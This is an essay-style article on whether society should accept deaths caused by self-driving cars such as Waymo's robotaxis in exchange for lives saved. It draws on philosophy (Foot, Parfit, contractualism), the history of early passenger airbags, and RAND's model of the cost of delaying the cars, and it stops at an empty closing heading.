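# Accepting Deaths Caused by Self-Driving Cars in Exchange for Lives Saved: The Cost-Benefit Argument and Its Critics

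## The argument for accepting some deaths

A self-driving car uses software to do all the driving within set conditions, with no human needed on standby to take over. Several companies run these cars as taxis, known as robotaxis. The best known, Waymo, is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries passengers in about a dozen American cities. Self-driving cars will sometimes kill people, as human drivers do. If they kill fewer people than human drivers do, replacing human drivers with them will reduce road deaths, but some people will die who would have lived without them. Companies, regulators, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether a society should accept those deaths in exchange for the lives saved, and on what terms.

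In October 2025, Kristen Korosec, transportation editor of the technology news site TechCrunch, interviewed Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, at a conference in San Francisco. Korosec asked her to suppose that self-driving cars had reduced road deaths in the United States and that one of them then caused a fatal crash. Korosec wanted to know whether the public would tolerate a death that a machine may have caused, as Slashdot's *Society Will Accept a Death Caused By a Robotaxi, Waymo Co-CEO Says* recounts. Mawakana answered, "I think that society will."

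Waymo's co-CEO attached conditions to her claim that society will accept a death. She said society has to hold companies to a high enough standard of safety, and companies have to publish their crash records, as Waymo does on its website. The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death* quotes her as saying that companies must "earn the right to make the roads safer", which she said a company has not done if it keeps its crash record private. She acknowledged that the cars would never prevent every crash. People at Waymo talk about when a fatal crash will happen, not whether, she said, and the company slows down when it finds a problem, as it did when its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

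Daily Dot reported that many people found the remark callous. In Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable*, the founder of an injury law firm (which has an obvious interest in the matter) called it "deeply disturbing" that a business would accept deaths as part of innovation. Weisberger (2025), in *When Waymo kills someone, it'll be ok*, mocked the idea that "math will make it moral". Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars* called the remark "mask-off utilitarian", meaning that it was based purely on the total good and harm the cars do, but conceded that the logic was hard to fault on those terms.

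Mawakana was forecasting what the public will tolerate, and that forecast could easily be wrong. Phil Koopman, an engineer who writes on the safety of automated vehicles, told a reader that comparing robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time is "what society will demand in practice". But the argument that the public *ought* to tolerate such a death could be sound even if most people never accepted it.

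The case Korosec described was still hypothetical for Waymo in August 2026. Reyes Law, another law firm, had counted three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars by then and found nothing establishing that a Waymo had caused any of the deaths. "Involving" is a broad term here. In the most recent crash, in Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the lane of an empty Waymo, which had already slowed to about 5 mph. Police said nobody was at fault, according to *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026).

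### The premises

Supporters usually give the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it has six steps:

1. Human drivers kill a large and known number of people each year. (Factual)
2. Self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. (Factual)
3. Holding self-driving cars back prolongs the higher death rate. (Factual, and a prediction)
4. So delay costs lives. (Factual: it follows from the three claims above)
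5. A death that a rule fails to prevent matters as much as a death that a new technology causes. (Moral)
6. So society should accept the deaths that self-driving cars cause, provided that the cars prevent more. (Moral)

Public debate tends to stop at "delay costs lives", which describes the effect of delay without showing that delay is wrong. Someone can agree that holding back robotaxis leads to more deaths and still think a government should hold them back, just as someone can agree that a lower speed limit would save lives and still oppose it. To show that a government has a duty to allow robotaxis, a supporter also needs the claim that deaths the cars cause and deaths they would prevent matter equally.

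The toll of human driving is the least disputed part of the argument. In the United States, 39,254 people died on the roads in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It also estimates that deaths between January and March 2026 were 4.3 per cent lower than in the same months of 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles. Worldwide, road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). The 21 per cent in that title is the fall in the death rate per head of population since 2011; the number of deaths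 fell by 9 per cent, as iRAP's *WHO new data* explains.

Both totals are falling, but robotaxis can explain almost none of the decline. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026, which is less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.3 trillion miles Americans drive each year, judging by the federal figures. The trend matters because the harm from delaying a technology until 2030, say, depends on how many people human drivers would kill in the meantime, and an estimate based on last year's total may be too high.

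The argument rests mostly on the claim that self-driving cars kill fewer people per mile, but there is less direct evidence for this than for the claim that they crash less. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the sort that people normally report to the police. Deaths are much rarer than crashes. At the national rate, 271.3 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about three deaths, which is a small number for a comparison. Supporters therefore infer fewer deaths from fewer crashes and injuries, which is reasonable but is not direct evidence. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman dismissed the statement that Waymo is already saving lives as "hype".

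The claim about delay is weaker than it looks, because a mile in a robotaxi lowers the death toll only if it replaces a mile that a human would have driven. Mawakana has said that demand for hired rides in San Francisco grew by 7 per cent in Waymo's first year there. Some of those extra rides presumably replaced private driving, but others may have replaced bus journeys or been trips that people would not otherwise have taken. She also said that robotaxis are held back by heavy snow, which Waymo's software is only beginning to handle, and by cities whose regulators are not ready. A government could end only the second of these delays by changing its policy.

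Rushing deployment can also reduce the number of lives saved. One reader of the newsletter Changing Lanes complained that even a company that follows every rule would spend years on paperwork, "causing many deaths". Another replied that anyone who wants to save the most lives over the long run should go at a measured pace now, since one catastrophe could set the whole technology back, as a crash did to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. So someone who cares only about the number of lives saved can still favour going slowly. The best pace depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how long the setback would last, and nobody has good figures for either.

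The moral premise draws the most criticism. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman accepts that self-driving cars should reduce total harm but calls this "only the starting point". The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* criticizes the enthusiasts' case as "a straightforward moral arithmetic". Mawakana has moved closer to that arithmetic since 2025, when she predicted in San Francisco that the public would accept a death. At Stanford in May 2026, she was asked what "safe enough" means. She cited a 13-fold reduction in crashes causing serious injury and replied that Waymo's record had turned the question into "whether or not saving lives is urgent", which suggested that delay also harms people (transcript in McDowell, 2026).

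### Which cars the argument covers

The premises are about self-driving cars, but many cars with "self-driving" in their name have only driver assistance, which is software that steers and brakes while a human must watch the road and remains responsible. The standard classification comes from SAE International, an engineering body, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive anywhere a human could). Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* places Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) at Level 2, which is driver assistance, and Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4, where the software is the driver within a defined area and set of conditions. At Level 3, the human may stop paying attention but must take over when the car alerts them.

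Evidence about cars with driver assistance does not carry over to cars that need no driver, or vice versa. The death rate of a car with driver assistance depends on both the software and the person watching it, whose behaviour changes as the software improves. In 2012, when Waymo was still a project within Google, it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to stay alert, but they shaved and put on make-up. According to Skeptic, one tester fell asleep at about 55 mph. "People trust the technology beyond its capability," Mawakana said at Stanford. The company gave up on driver assistance and has since worked only on cars that need no driver.

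A supporter who cites Waymo's crash record to defend Tesla's supervised software is using evidence about one system to judge a different one. A critic who cites Autopilot crashes against Waymo makes the same mistake.

### Identified and statistical victims

Suppose robotaxis prevent several deaths in a city in one year, but one robotaxi kills a cyclist. The cyclist is an identified victim, a known person who has come to harm, and investigators can say where and when she died and what the software did. Nobody can identify the people who were spared, and they don't know it themselves, because all that happened to them is that their risk went down. If the city bans robotaxis, their risk will go up again, and some of them will die as statistical victims, meaning unknown members of a group whose risk somebody has raised.

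Advocates sometimes illustrate the statistics with the story of one victim. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* describes a friend killed by a drunk driver and expresses "concerns about not deploying autonomous vehicles". Such stories are effective, and they are fair insofar as they remind readers that the total consists of people. But they don't have quite the same force as the story of an identified robotaxi victim, because no one can show that a particular robotaxi would have been on that road that night in place of that driver if regulators had allowed it.

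This difference affects regulators, who can err by permitting cars that go on to kill people or by blocking cars that would have saved people. When a permitted car kills someone, there is an investigation, and the permit has an official's signature on it. The people whom blocked cars would have saved die in ordinary crashes, and their families rightly blame the driver who was drunk, texting or asleep. They do not think to blame an official who turned down a robotaxi company three years earlier. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore wait longer to approve the cars than one who wants to minimise deaths.

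Supporters conclude that caution also causes deaths, which are easy to overlook. Zipper (2026), a critic of the industry, says their case implies that rules which hinder the cars "are effectively killing people". He presents this as a sign of how far supporters have gone, but a supporter could accept it.

Still, the lopsided blame partly reflects the quality of the evidence rather than bias alone. The cyclist's death is certain, but the number of lives saved is an estimate, often made by the company that wants the permit. David Harkey, president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said when the institute's study came out that the federal data system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion continuously. This uncertainty is a good reason to discount the promised benefit, though it will become a weaker reason as the data improve.

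Another part of the disagreement is about consent, which better data will not resolve. On Slashdot, one reader pointed out that the overall benefits of vaccination don't comfort the parents of a child who suffers a rare side effect either, yet vaccination programmes are still a good idea. Another reader argued that patients hear about a drug's risks from a doctor before they take it, while nobody who shares a road with robotaxis has chosen to. Supporters can reply that nobody chose to share the road with drunk drivers, but the state forbids drunk driving, while it licenses robotaxis.

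### A hundred deaths prevented, ten caused

Suppose human drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year, and a new technology prevents 100 of those deaths but causes 10 others. The total falls to 1,000 − 100 + 10 = 910, so the net lives saved (deaths prevented minus deaths caused) are 90 a year.

Supporters focus on the net 90 lives saved each year. Banning the technology would spare ten people a year but let a hundred others die, so each month of delay means seven or eight more deaths on balance. Critics object that the ten did nothing to deserve their deaths, and supporters reply that the same is true of the hundred.

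A critic first asks whether all ten deaths are unavoidable. Suppose engineers know how to prevent eight of them. Then the current technology should be compared with the repaired version, which would save 98 lives a year, as well as with no technology at all. The supporter can correctly reply that the company should make the repair while the cars keep running, because taking them off the road for a month would lose 7.5 lives and gain nothing if the repair would have come just as soon anyway. But if the company wouldn't fix the fault until somebody stopped its cars, a month's halt would save eight lives a year afterward and within a year make up for the lives lost. A year's halt would lose 90 lives and take more than eleven years to make up for them. The two sides could agree on morals here and still disagree about how long the repair would take and whether the company can be trusted to make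 it unprompted.

The critic also asks who the ten are. They may be passengers who chose the ride or pedestrians who got nothing from it, and the figure of 90 is the same in both cases. It would also be the same for a technology that prevented all 1,000 of the old deaths but killed 910 other people, which hardly anyone would regard as the same trade-off.

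## When the people killed are not the people who would have died

The philosopher Patrick Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*, an essay for the magazine Wired, asked how far a fall in road deaths can justify self-driving cars if they kill people who would otherwise have lived. Road crashes were then killing about 32,000 people a year in the United States. Lin supposed that the cars halved that number, and pointed out that the 16,000 lives saved would be a net figure. The cars might save 20,000 people who would otherwise have died and play a part in the deaths of 4,000 who would otherwise have lived:

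32,000 − 20,000 + 4,000 = 16,000

Lin then imagined that the cars could cut deaths by only 1,000, saving all 32,000 of the original victims but killing 31,000 other people. He thought that "we wouldn't be so quick to accept this trade". A supporter could insist that the cars save at least two or three people for each one they kill, but Lin found any such ratio arbitrary. But Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar at Stanford, had put a similar dilemma to audiences and found them largely unconcerned as long as more people were saved than killed.

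The harsher version is less unusual than it looks. A fatal crash usually requires two road users to reach the same spot within a second or so of each other, and almost any change to traffic alters which road users meet. If a country lowered its speed limits and road deaths fell by 3 per cent, many of the people killed the following year would probably have lived under the old limits. Nobody objects to speed limits for that reason. So the discomfort must come from something other than the change of victims, most likely from readers picturing the cars killing 31,000 people.

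### Parfit's problem and Lin's reply

Lin compared his puzzle with the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984. Suppose a society uses up a natural resource instead of conserving it, and later generations live worse lives as a result. The policy also affects which couples meet and when they conceive, so most of the people living in the depleted world would never have been born if the society had conserved the resource. They cannot say that depletion made them worse off, since their alternative was not to exist. Most people still think depletion is wrong, which suggests that a policy can be wrong without making anyone worse off.

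Parfit's case is only partly comparable. It is hard because nobody has a complaint, whereas the 4,000 new victims have an obvious one because they already exist and the cars kill them. Lin acknowledged this and called it "clearly bad". The cases are alike only in that a policy can change which people fare badly, so a lower death toll doesn't mean that nobody is worse off.

Lin also defended the cars, arguing that chance already decides which 32,000 people die each year and that there is no reason why it should be those people rather than others. If so, there is nothing wrong with replacing them with a different set of unlucky people. He also argued that the cars would not violate the new victims' rights, because no one has a right not to be the victim of an accident.

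This reply works as long as the new victims are as random as the old ones. It fails if, say, the cars mostly kill cyclists, because cyclists could then predict that the exchange would leave them worse off. The reply also depends on the deaths being true accidents. Although people have no right to be free of bad luck, they have a claim against a company that knowingly leaves a dangerous fault in place.

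### Counting the dead

Consequentialists, who judge an action by its results, accept both of Lin's exchanges because each leaves fewer people dead. American regulators have worked in roughly this way for decades. Morgan-Knapp (2015) recounts in *Nonconsequentialist Precaution* that President Reagan ordered federal agencies in 1981 to choose regulations that maximise net benefits to society, and that Presidents Clinton and Obama reaffirmed the order.

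A consequentialist does have a reason to prefer a wide ratio of lives saved to new deaths, because both numbers are estimates. If the cars are expected to save 32,000 people and kill 31,000, and the second figure is 4 per cent too low, they save nobody on balance. If they are expected to save 20,000 and kill 4,000, new deaths could reach almost five times the estimate before the benefit disappeared.

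That still leaves out what bothers most people about the harsher exchange. With perfect data, a consequentialist would approve it.

### Killing and letting die

Many people believe that it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. Philippa Foot gave this belief its best-known modern defence in a 1967 essay. She imagined the driver of a runaway tram who will hit five men working on the track unless he steers onto another track, where he will hit one. Most people think he should steer towards the one. But most people also think that doctors must not kill a healthy man to make a serum from his body that would save five patients. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, but the doctors can avoid killing anyone.

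A robotaxi company can also avoid killing anyone by keeping its cars off the road. In Lin's milder example, it would then allow human drivers to kill 20,000 people it could have saved, but it would not have killed the 4,000. On Foot's view, a death among the 4,000 matters more than a death among the 20,000, so the supporters' moral premise that the two kinds of death matter equally is false.

The company differs from the doctors in two other ways. The doctors need the healthy man's body, while the company gains nothing from a cyclist's death and would much prefer her to live. The company also exposes a great many people to a small risk, as every human driver does, rather than choosing a particular man and killing him for certain. A strict ban on endangering some people to save others would rule out ambulances, because they put other road users at risk when they rush to an emergency.

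So the distinction gives extra weight to the 4,000 deaths but doesn't necessarily rule out the cars. Someone who thinks causing a death is three times as bad as allowing one would approve the milder exchange, weighing 12,000 against 20,000, and reject the harsher one, weighing 93,000 against 32,000. Any weight from two to four gives the same two answers, so people can agree with Lin's instinct without defending a precise figure.

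### Who does the killing

Foot's distinction applies differently to each party that puts a robotaxi on the road. The company comes closest to the role of Foot's driver. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, observes that the people who program a car make their choices before any emergency arises. An engineer who decides how much room the car should leave when it passes a bicycle doesn't know whom the decision will affect but, unlike a human driver who swerves, has months to think about it and applies it to thousands of cars at once.

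A regulator who licenses self-driving cars seems only to allow deaths, whereas one who bans them actively stops somebody else from offering a safer ride. A ban is closer to holding back a rescuer than to failing to attempt a rescue. The distinction between doing and allowing may therefore give a company a good reason not to launch the cars, but a government a much weaker reason to stop it.

Philosophers still disagree about the case closest to the regulator's. Judith Jarvis Thomson changed Foot's example so that a bystander, instead of the driver, could divert the tram with a switch. She at first accepted that the bystander may do so, but by 2008 she had decided that he may not.

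The rider in a self-driving car doesn't steer and can't inspect the software, but the car makes the trip because she ordered it, and she gets the benefit. Kauppinen draws on Jeff McMahan's example of a conscientious driver, who maintains his car well and drives carefully until freak circumstances send it towards a pedestrian. McMahan doesn't blame the driver, but thinks that if someone must suffer, it should be the driver, who chose a risky activity, rather than the pedestrian. Kauppinen concludes that designers should by default put the higher risk of harm on a car's user rather than on an innocent outsider. A rider has less control than McMahan's driver, and so presumably less responsibility, but she has more responsibility than a passer-by.

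Kauppinen argues that comparing deaths requires considering who is responsible for the danger. He describes three students who race each other home, leap over a wall and land in front of a truck, whose driver can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. He thinks she should not do it, even though three people are likely to die instead of one, because the students created the danger. Some of the people self-driving cars save will be drunk or reckless drivers who would have died in crashes they caused. Kauppinen would not regard a sober pedestrian's death as an even exchange for saving one of them. He accepts that the cars may reduce total risk, but holds that society has to weigh that reduction against a likely increase in unjust harm.

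### Judging by the risk or by the result

Contractualist philosophers ask whether one could justify a policy to each person it affects. In the leading version, T. M. Scanlon's, an act is wrong if it breaks a set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two restrictions on what counts as reasonable. People may object only on their own behalf, so their complaints cannot be added together. And a person may not reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more heavily. Nobody may therefore kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because none of the ten million has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

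Contractualists disagree about risk. In one of Endörfer's examples, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when a piece of a passing aeroplane falls on him. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury over a lifetime, so about ten of them will be hurt.

Ex ante contractualists judge a policy by the risk each person faces beforehand. They permit flying because a one-in-a-million chance of injury is a smaller burden than losing air travel. Ex post contractualists judge a policy by what happens to each person afterwards. They compare Jeb's lost arm with someone else's missed holiday, so they have to forbid flying unless somebody compensates Jeb. Sophia Reibetanz, whom Endörfer quotes, argues that the victim's complaint should reflect the full harm "even if we cannot identify the person in advance".

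*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) is a central defence of the ex ante side. In Endörfer's account of Johann Frick's vaccination cases, Frick breaks a mass programme down into separate gambles, one for each person. If the gamble is a good one for every individual, one can justify the whole programme to each of them, even while knowing that it will harm some.

Both of Lin's exchanges are acceptable under the same method, provided that everyone faces the same risk. The United States had about 316 million people in 2013, so 32,000 deaths meant that each person's yearly risk was roughly 1 in 9,900. The risk would fall to 1 in 19,800 with 16,000 deaths and to 1 in 10,200 with 31,000, so everyone would be safer in both cases, though only slightly in the second. Morgan-Knapp uses an example about pollution to show that ex ante contractualists agree with a cost-benefit analysis whenever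 everyone expects to gain.

The ex post answer is less clear for robotaxis than for the aeroplane. A person killed by a robotaxi has the strongest possible complaint, but so does a person killed by a human driver because the government kept robotaxis off the road. Contractualists cannot add complaints together, so the 20,000 and the 4,000 tie. Scanlon suggested in his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other* that numbers may break such a tie. If he is right, an ex post contractualist can accept cars that save lives on balance and still reject cars that kill people and offer only cheaper rides in return.

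Both versions have awkward consequences. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2012) argues that many principles contractualists have proposed in effect add up harms, and that the rest "would rule out all action" if extended to ordinary risky conduct, since even driving to a café might kill someone. According to Morgan-Knapp, Scanlon has since conceded that his original ex post approach may have been a mistake.

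Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante version of contractualism has implications that many opponents of consequentialism would find very hard to accept. One difficulty is that its verdict can depend on whether anyone knows who will die. Suppose a city knows that a fleet will kill one resident next year and save ten. As long as nobody knows who will die, the fleet is a good gamble for everyone. If somebody then learned who it would be, that resident could reject the fleet, though the number of deaths would be the same.

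### Passenger airbags

Robotaxis have killed too few people to show how accepting some deaths to save more lives works in practice. Front airbags are an earlier example. They killed several hundred Americans while saving tens of thousands, and federal investigators examined each death.

By 15 November 1996, according to NHTSA's *The Safety Problem*, airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people and killed 51, or about 33 saved for each one killed. The ratio was much worse for passenger airbags, which had saved 164 people and killed 32, almost exactly the ratio of 20,000 to 4,000 in Lin's example. Of those 32 people, 31 were children and the other was a 98-year-old woman.

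The children died because of where they were when the airbag went off. An airbag has to fill within about 50 milliseconds, before the passenger is thrown forward from the seat, so it comes out with great force. It cushions someone sitting back but hits anyone within two or three inches of the cover with its full force. A baby in a rear-facing seat is always that close, and an older child without a belt slides forward when the driver brakes. Short drivers, most of them women, were also at risk because they sat near the wheel.

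The force of early airbags also reflected a choice about whom to protect. In the early 1980s fewer than 15 per cent of Americans wore seat belts, so the federal standard required airbags to protect an unbelted adult dummy in a 30 mph crash, which took a powerful bag. In an official study, *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, Kahane (2006) found that these early bags caused about 42 per cent of the deaths in frontal crashes among front-seat passengers aged 12 and under, who would otherwise have survived. Among drivers, the bags caused about a quarter of one per cent of the deaths.

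Officials had not meant to sacrifice anyone. A government report in 1980 predicted that airbags would give "substantial crash protection to small children", and a press release in May 1995 still described them as good for most children. Kahane reports that by the end of that year, crash statistics showed that the bags had raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten. After that, no one could justify the early passenger airbag to a child by saying it was a good bet for her. It was still a very good bet for adults, and the total number of lives saved kept rising.

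Switching off every passenger airbag would have caused about five deaths for each one it prevented, but keeping the existing airbags would also have done harm. NHTSA projected that if every car had a passenger airbag of the existing kind, the airbags would save 714 passengers a year and kill 128 children. Ricardo Martinez, who ran the agency at the time, later described the problem in NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010): "What do you do when life-saving equipment turns out to be life-taking?"

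The agency kept the airbags and tried to change who was in front of them and how hard they hit:

- **Warnings.** It had told parents in 1991 not to put rear-facing seats in front of an airbag. In October 1995 it began urging them to put all children in the back, and a year later it ordered blunter labels.
- **Switches.** From 1995 carmakers could fit an off switch in pickup trucks with no back seat. From January 1998 other owners with a good reason could have one installed at their own expense.
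- **Redesign.** In March 1997 the agency relaxed the test for unbelted dummies, which let carmakers use less forceful bags in their 1998 and 1999 models. A later rule from NHTSA (2000) required airbags designed to be safer for small women and young children.

The redesign worked better than the agency had expected. Kahane found that, over the same years, the new airbags killed children in low- and moderate-speed crashes at a rate 83 per cent lower than the old ones did. The rate was 93 per cent lower than before 1998, but that comparison also reflects children's move to the back seat. The share of surveyed parents who thought it safe for a child of eight or under to sit in front of an airbag fell from 78 per cent in 1996 to 18 per cent in 2002.

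The agency had feared that weaker airbags might raise deaths among unbelted adults by as much as 16 per cent. Kahane found no significant change for adults, belted or unbelted. Most, if not all, of the children's deaths had therefore not been necessary to save the adults. The early airbags did save lives on balance, but anyone who defended them on that ground in 1996 would have been wrong to assume that they couldn't have done so without causing those deaths.

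By January 2009 frontal airbags had killed a confirmed 296 people, 191 of them children, and saved an estimated 28,244, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). On the passenger side, the cumulative ratio of lives saved to deaths had risen from 5 to about 26. Airbags killed 52 people in 1997, the worst year, and one in 2008. The decline took a decade partly because the old airbags stayed on the road until people scrapped their cars. Nearly 90 per cent of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998.

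### When one group is worse off

Early airbags are an example of risk transfer, in which total harm falls but some group faces greater risk than before. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014), Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, raises the same possibility for self-driving cars, with an example he credits to Lin. Deaths among people in cars might fall while deaths among cyclists rose, and society might reject the cars even though fewer people died overall. Goodall was answering the claim that any work on ethics that delays the cars leads to more deaths, which he called "perhaps the strongest argument" against such work.

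Some invented figures show why the total can mislead. Imagine a city where self-driving cars reduce road deaths from 100 a year to 60:

| Group | People | Deaths before | Deaths after | Change in each person's yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car users | 900,000 | 90 | 45 | Down 50 in a million |
| Cyclists | 50,000 | 10 | 15 | Up 100 in a million |

A consequentialist counts 40 lives saved each year. An ex ante contractualist compares individuals and finds that the cars increase each cyclist's risk by twice as much as a ban would increase each car user's. On this view, the cyclists can reasonably reject the cars, even though there are far fewer of them. Lin's point about arbitrary victims does not help here, because the five extra deaths occur among people who could know beforehand that they would be at greater risk.

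Under the ex ante view, cyclists can't veto every increase in their risk. If the cars killed one extra cyclist a year instead of five, each cyclist's risk would rise by 20 in a million, and car users would have the stronger complaint. Morgan-Knapp considers a stricter rule, under which a government may permit a risky activity only if nobody can expect to lose by it. He recognises that this rule could prohibit almost all industry. One way to avoid this, which he takes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is to judge a whole system of risk-taking rather than each activity on its own. Cyclists might accept a somewhat greater risk from robotaxis if they gained from the other risks their society allows and had as much say over those risks as anyone else.

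Using today's roads as the baseline is also a problem, because cyclists already face a high risk from other people's cars and never agreed to that either. A fleet that left their risk unchanged would pass the stricter test, but all of the gain would go to people in cars.

Small engineering decisions that nobody thinks of as moral can shift risk from one group to another. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for a self-driving car that, when it is in the middle lane between a large truck and a small car, moves closer to the small car to make a serious crash less likely. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without either group being asked. If people on low incomes tend to own the smaller, cheaper cars, software meant only to improve safety could shift risk onto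 the poor.

### Consent and compensation

Consent is easiest to obtain from riders, who can read about the risks and take a bus instead. The airbag switch gave a similar choice to families with a good reason to want it, although parents made that choice for the children who bore the risk. Cyclists have no such choice. They could vote on whether to allow robotaxis in their city, but car users outnumber them 18 to 1 in the example above, and a vote they were certain to lose would hardly count as their consent.

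Compensation can be paid before or after an injury. Endörfer supposes that $500,000 would fully make up for an injury like Jeb's. An airline could pay that sum to each person it injures, or it could pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million risk of injury. Both schemes have the same expected value before anyone knows who will be hit, so an ex ante contractualist has trouble explaining why Jeb is entitled to more than his 50 cents. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb he is owed nothing more, and counts this against the ex ante view. He also argues that if victims are fully compensated afterwards, an ex post contractualist no longer has to forbid flying.

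That solution works better for injuries than for deaths. Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which requires that the payment leave the victim no worse off than if the harm had never happened. No payment can do that for someone who has died. Money can support her children, and having to pay it gives a company a reason to prevent the next death, but neither effect removes her own complaint.

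Where possible, it is better to remove the extra risk than to compensate people for it. Endörfer cites a principle from Yunmeng Cai that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at lower risk. By that principle, people could reasonably reject the risk from early airbags once weaker bags were available. In the imaginary city, the company could program its cars to leave cyclists more room, or the city could charge a fee on each robotaxi trip and spend it on protected cycle lanes. Suppose leaving more room prevented the five extra cyclist deaths each year but made trips slower, so that some people went back to driving themselves and five more car users died. The total would still be 60, and no group would be at greater risk than before the cars arrived.

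## RAND's estimate of what waiting would cost

Early airbags killed children, but people also died because airbags were slow to arrive. The technology was reasonably mature by the early 1970s, yet the federal government did not require airbags in every new car until the end of the 1990s. Nidhi Kalra (2017) told Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that airbags might have prevented thousands of deaths in between. Later that year, Kalra and David Groves, her colleague at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, estimated how many people would die because of a similar wait for self-driving cars. They concluded that holding the cars back until they were nearly perfect could, in some circumstances, lead to more than half a million additional American deaths.

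In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of the regulator NHTSA, said "We can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect," and asked how many lives might be lost by waiting. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents the model that Kalra and Groves built to answer his question.

### How the model works

In RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared three rules for when regulators allow consumers to start using self-driving cars. The most permissive rule requires the cars to be 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. The other two require them to be 75 or 90 per cent safer, which some people might call nearly perfect, according to the report's abstract.

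The model's user supplies its assumptions about the future. These include how fast traffic would grow without self-driving cars and how much safer ordinary cars would become. The user also sets when self-driving cars go on sale, how quickly they spread, and how much extra travel they encourage. The remaining assumptions are how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, and whether cars already on the road can receive the improvements. From these assumptions, the model estimates deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) makes clear that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve.

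Leaving extra travel aside, the core of the calculation is short:

lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × share of miles the cars drive × how much safer they are

If human drivers would kill 40,000 people a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer would save 40,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 400 lives a year by driving 10 per cent of the miles, or 1 per cent of the deaths. Cars that are 90 per cent safer would save 3,600 over the same miles, and 28,800 if they drove 80 per cent of all miles.

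Extra travel can easily cancel the smallest of these savings. The 10 per cent of miles that the cars take over would lead to 4,000 deaths with human drivers and 3,600 with the cars. If the cars are so cheap or convenient that people travel 11 per cent further in them, deaths return to about 4,000. Koopman thinks cheaper miles are likely to increase driving, and that total deaths could rise even if the cars are moderately safer. If the cars are 90 per cent safer, people would have to travel ten times as far in them to cancel the gain.

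### The published example

Kalra and Groves ran the model on 500 scenarios. RAND illustrated the results with this pair:

| | Release early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10 per cent better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect by | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars drive 80 per cent of miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

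In this example, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers trust the nearly perfect cars more and so adopt them faster. Those cars take 30 years to reach 80 per cent of miles driven, instead of 40.

Early release saved more lives in most of the 500 scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. For the short term, the full report's wording is "nearly all conditions", as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). Gizmodo's *We Need To Be Okay With Self-Driving Cars That Crash, Researchers Say* puts the gain at thousands of lives after 15 years and hundreds of thousands after 30.

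The short-term finding is weaker because early self-driving cars drive few miles and are only slightly safer, so releasing them early saves few lives. If engineers reached the 75 per cent threshold after three years of testing and buyers then adopted the cars quickly, an earlier release might have saved almost no additional lives.

The long-term finding is impressive, but "every scenario" means only those Kalra and Groves tried. They chose the ranges, and the 500 runs are not a random sample of possible futures. The finding doesn't depend on any single setting within those ranges, but it could fail in a future outside them.

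### Which assumptions matter most

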